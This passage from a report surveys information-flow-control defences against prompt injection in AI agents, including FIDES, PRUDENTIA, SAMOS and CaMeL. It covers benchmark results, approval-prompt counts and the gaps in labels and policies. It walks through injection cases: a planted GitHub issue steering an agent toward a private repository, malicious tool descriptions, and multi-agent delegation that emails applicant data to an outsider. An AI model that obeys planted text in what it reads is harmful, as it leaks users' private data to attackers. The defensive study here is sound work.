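FIDES completed an average of about 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent and 42% for an ordinary agent under the same kind of rules. It did worse than the ordinary agent on travel because the rules allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding that text only made the work harder. GPT-4o also confused variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

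The result of zero successful attacks depends on good labels, and the labels in this test were unusually good. AgentDojo doesn't supply labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of the places where an attacker will plant text.

Costa and colleagues don't report how much computation FIDES uses. They say that each question to the quarantined model adds a step and that they haven't optimised the system. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes a "token count explosion" with FIDES in the graphical-interface tests.

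### Labels as a way to ask less often

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that figures like these leave out the main benefit of labels, which is fewer approval prompts. Real products already ask for approval before consequential actions, but a host with labels has to ask only about calls that it can't show to be safe. A fair comparison would therefore include the number of prompts.

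PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES. Its planner receives the rules and the label of its own context, so it can look for a plan that complies. The table gives its developers' AgentDojo results with o3-mini.

| Agent | Prompts in all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
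| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

Even the first agent asked for approval only about once for every two of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The difference was larger in a browser test, where an ordinary agent needed one to four approvals per task and PRUDENTIA needed none. But that test had only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither depends on the page's content.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text. Suppose Ana receives an email with ten things to do. She can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls, and the planner then treats the email as trusted. But if she overlooks a planted instruction, the host won't prompt her to approve the actions that follow from it.

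The security result assumes that a person would notice and stop any harmful call they were prompted to approve. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment didn't, even early in a session, so asking for approval less often wouldn't make the assumption true.

### SAMOS

An administrator who can't change the host's planner could put the check between the host and its servers. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes such a system, called SAMOS. The host's settings list a gateway in place of the MCP servers, so every MCP tool call passes through it. Someone gives each tool two labels, each high or low, one for the confidentiality of what it reads and one for the confidentiality of where it writes. The gateway tracks a single confidentiality level for the whole session.

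Ntousakis applies this to the GitHub demonstration by Invariant Labs. When the agent reads issues in the public repository, the session becomes low. The planted issue then leads the agent to request a file from a private repository, which is high, and SAMOS's gateway blocks the request before the agent has any private data to leak.

The thesis has only this one case study, with no benchmark and no figures for task success or cost. The case also shows a problem with labelling tools instead of data. GitHub's tool for reading files works on both public and private repositories, so no single label is right for it. Ntousakis suggests the server could report each repository's level or offer two separate tools. A mail tool has the same problem, because it can write to Maria or to a stranger.

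Under the policy in the GitHub example, Ana's price comparison would fail because reading the supplier's page would make the session low, and the gateway would then block the assistant from opening the contract. SAMOS also has no label for trust, so a stranger's email in Ana's private mailbox would count as highly confidential, and nothing would mark it as text that shouldn't determine the assistant's actions.

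SAMOS is simple to adopt because a company can add a gateway without changing the model or labelling every document. But somebody has to label the tools by hand, and the design assumes that the tools can be trusted.

### What the guarantee covers

The central guarantee, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states formally, is that changing data labelled as untrusted can't change any value the system counts as trusted. If the labels and the enforcing code are correct, nothing the supplier puts on its page can affect whom the assistant writes to, whichever model is used and however many times the supplier tries. The supplier can still affect what the message says. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email leads the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and the rules allow the assistant to send it.

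Correct labels can be hard to define. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but treated the amounts as trusted, even though an outsider who sends a payment chooses its amount. The model classified a large amount as suspicious and changed the password, which the rules allowed.

The policy matters as much as the labels. An example policy in *The LLMbda Calculus* requires an email's subject and body to be trusted but lets the address come from untrusted text. An outsider could then redirect the message but not change it. Willison's example requires a trusted recipient, which prevents this.

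All these designs have to trust some of their input. CaMeL and FIDES trust the user's request, so if Ana pastes a paragraph from a website into it, the planner receives that paragraph as her instruction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this among the gaps to close before companies deploy the system. CaMeL and FIDES also trust tool descriptions, so the malicious description in the first WhatsApp test would have reached the planner as trusted text. The strict rule could still have blocked the leak, because the researchers' number was not among the permitted readers of the chats. The looser rule would have allowed it, because the action would have counted as trusted.

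A host that displays images from outside sources would have to check the agent's replies to the user as well as its tool calls, because an image in a reply can leak data, as happened in EchoLeak. Costa and colleagues treat replies as harmless and check only tool calls.

FIDES doesn't prevent indirect leaks. Suppose the assistant opens the supplier's order page only if the rival's price is higher. The address contains nothing from the contract, but the supplier can infer something about the price from the visit. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee that would cover such cases, but rejected it because it would in effect stop an agent that had read something private from making any call outsiders can observe. *Operationalizing CaMeL* raises a similar concern about timing, since a program's running time can depend on the private data it handles.

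### When agents call other agents

Labels can also disappear when one agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' database, which contained planted text, and the coordinating agent stored the result as untrusted data. But it then included the summary in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated those instructions as a trusted request from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

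Each agent had followed its own rules. The researchers' fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Labels stay attached to the data as it moves, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks in their benchmark succeeded, but the success rate on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

### Tasks that depend on what the text says

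Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by whether the agent can plan them without reading any tool results. The agent can't do so for 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks and about 43% of banking and Slack tasks, or about 20 of the 97 in total. Some banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A system that correctly prevents outside text from determining the agent's actions will block these tasks.

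Ana's late order is this kind of task. A message from the courier might mean the assistant should check a customs form, a payment or the warehouse's stock. CaMeL's planner could write a branch for each of these in advance, and the courier's message would then determine which one runs. The message couldn't add a branch, so the method works only if the planner has already written one for the cause of the delay.

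FIDES has a more flexible option, in which the planner can ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as "customs", "payment" or "stock", and read only the answer. One word from a list of three can't carry a planted instruction. Whoever wrote the message can still lie about the cause, and a long series of questions would give that person more influence over the plan. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it, so their results don't show how well it works.

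### Successors and use in products

CaMeL's interpreter checks each call just before it runs, so a long task may fail at its last step. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a diagram of every path it could take, then uses a model checker, software that proves properties of such diagrams, to look for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner receives that path as an example and tries again. Before Ana's assistant opened a web page, CaMeLoT could reject a plan to take the recipient's address from it. CaMeLoT can't check facts that emerge only during the task, such as who may read a particular file, so CaMeL still has to check those.

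Other successors haven't clearly solved the loss of usefulness. TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, completed 64% of travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1% for CaMeL. With o4-mini, it completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four settings. ELBA, from *Language-Based Agent Control*, completed 37 of 84 Slack tasks with policies, compared with 20 for CaMeL. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two finer-grained approaches. NeuroTaint tracks untrusted influence through models as well as ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources influenced a call's sensitive arguments.

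The clearest sign of use outside research is Microsoft's release of FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) announced the release on 20 May. According to Microsoft's documentation, the software labels every piece of content and enforces policies before a sensitive tool runs. Neither page gives the number of agents that use it. In July, the personal newsletter *Data Security & AI Report* (rodneymhungu, 2026) still listed information-flow control at Microsoft as experimental research. The two descriptions may be compatible, because a feature in a toolkit protects nobody until a developer turns it on and sets the labels and policies.
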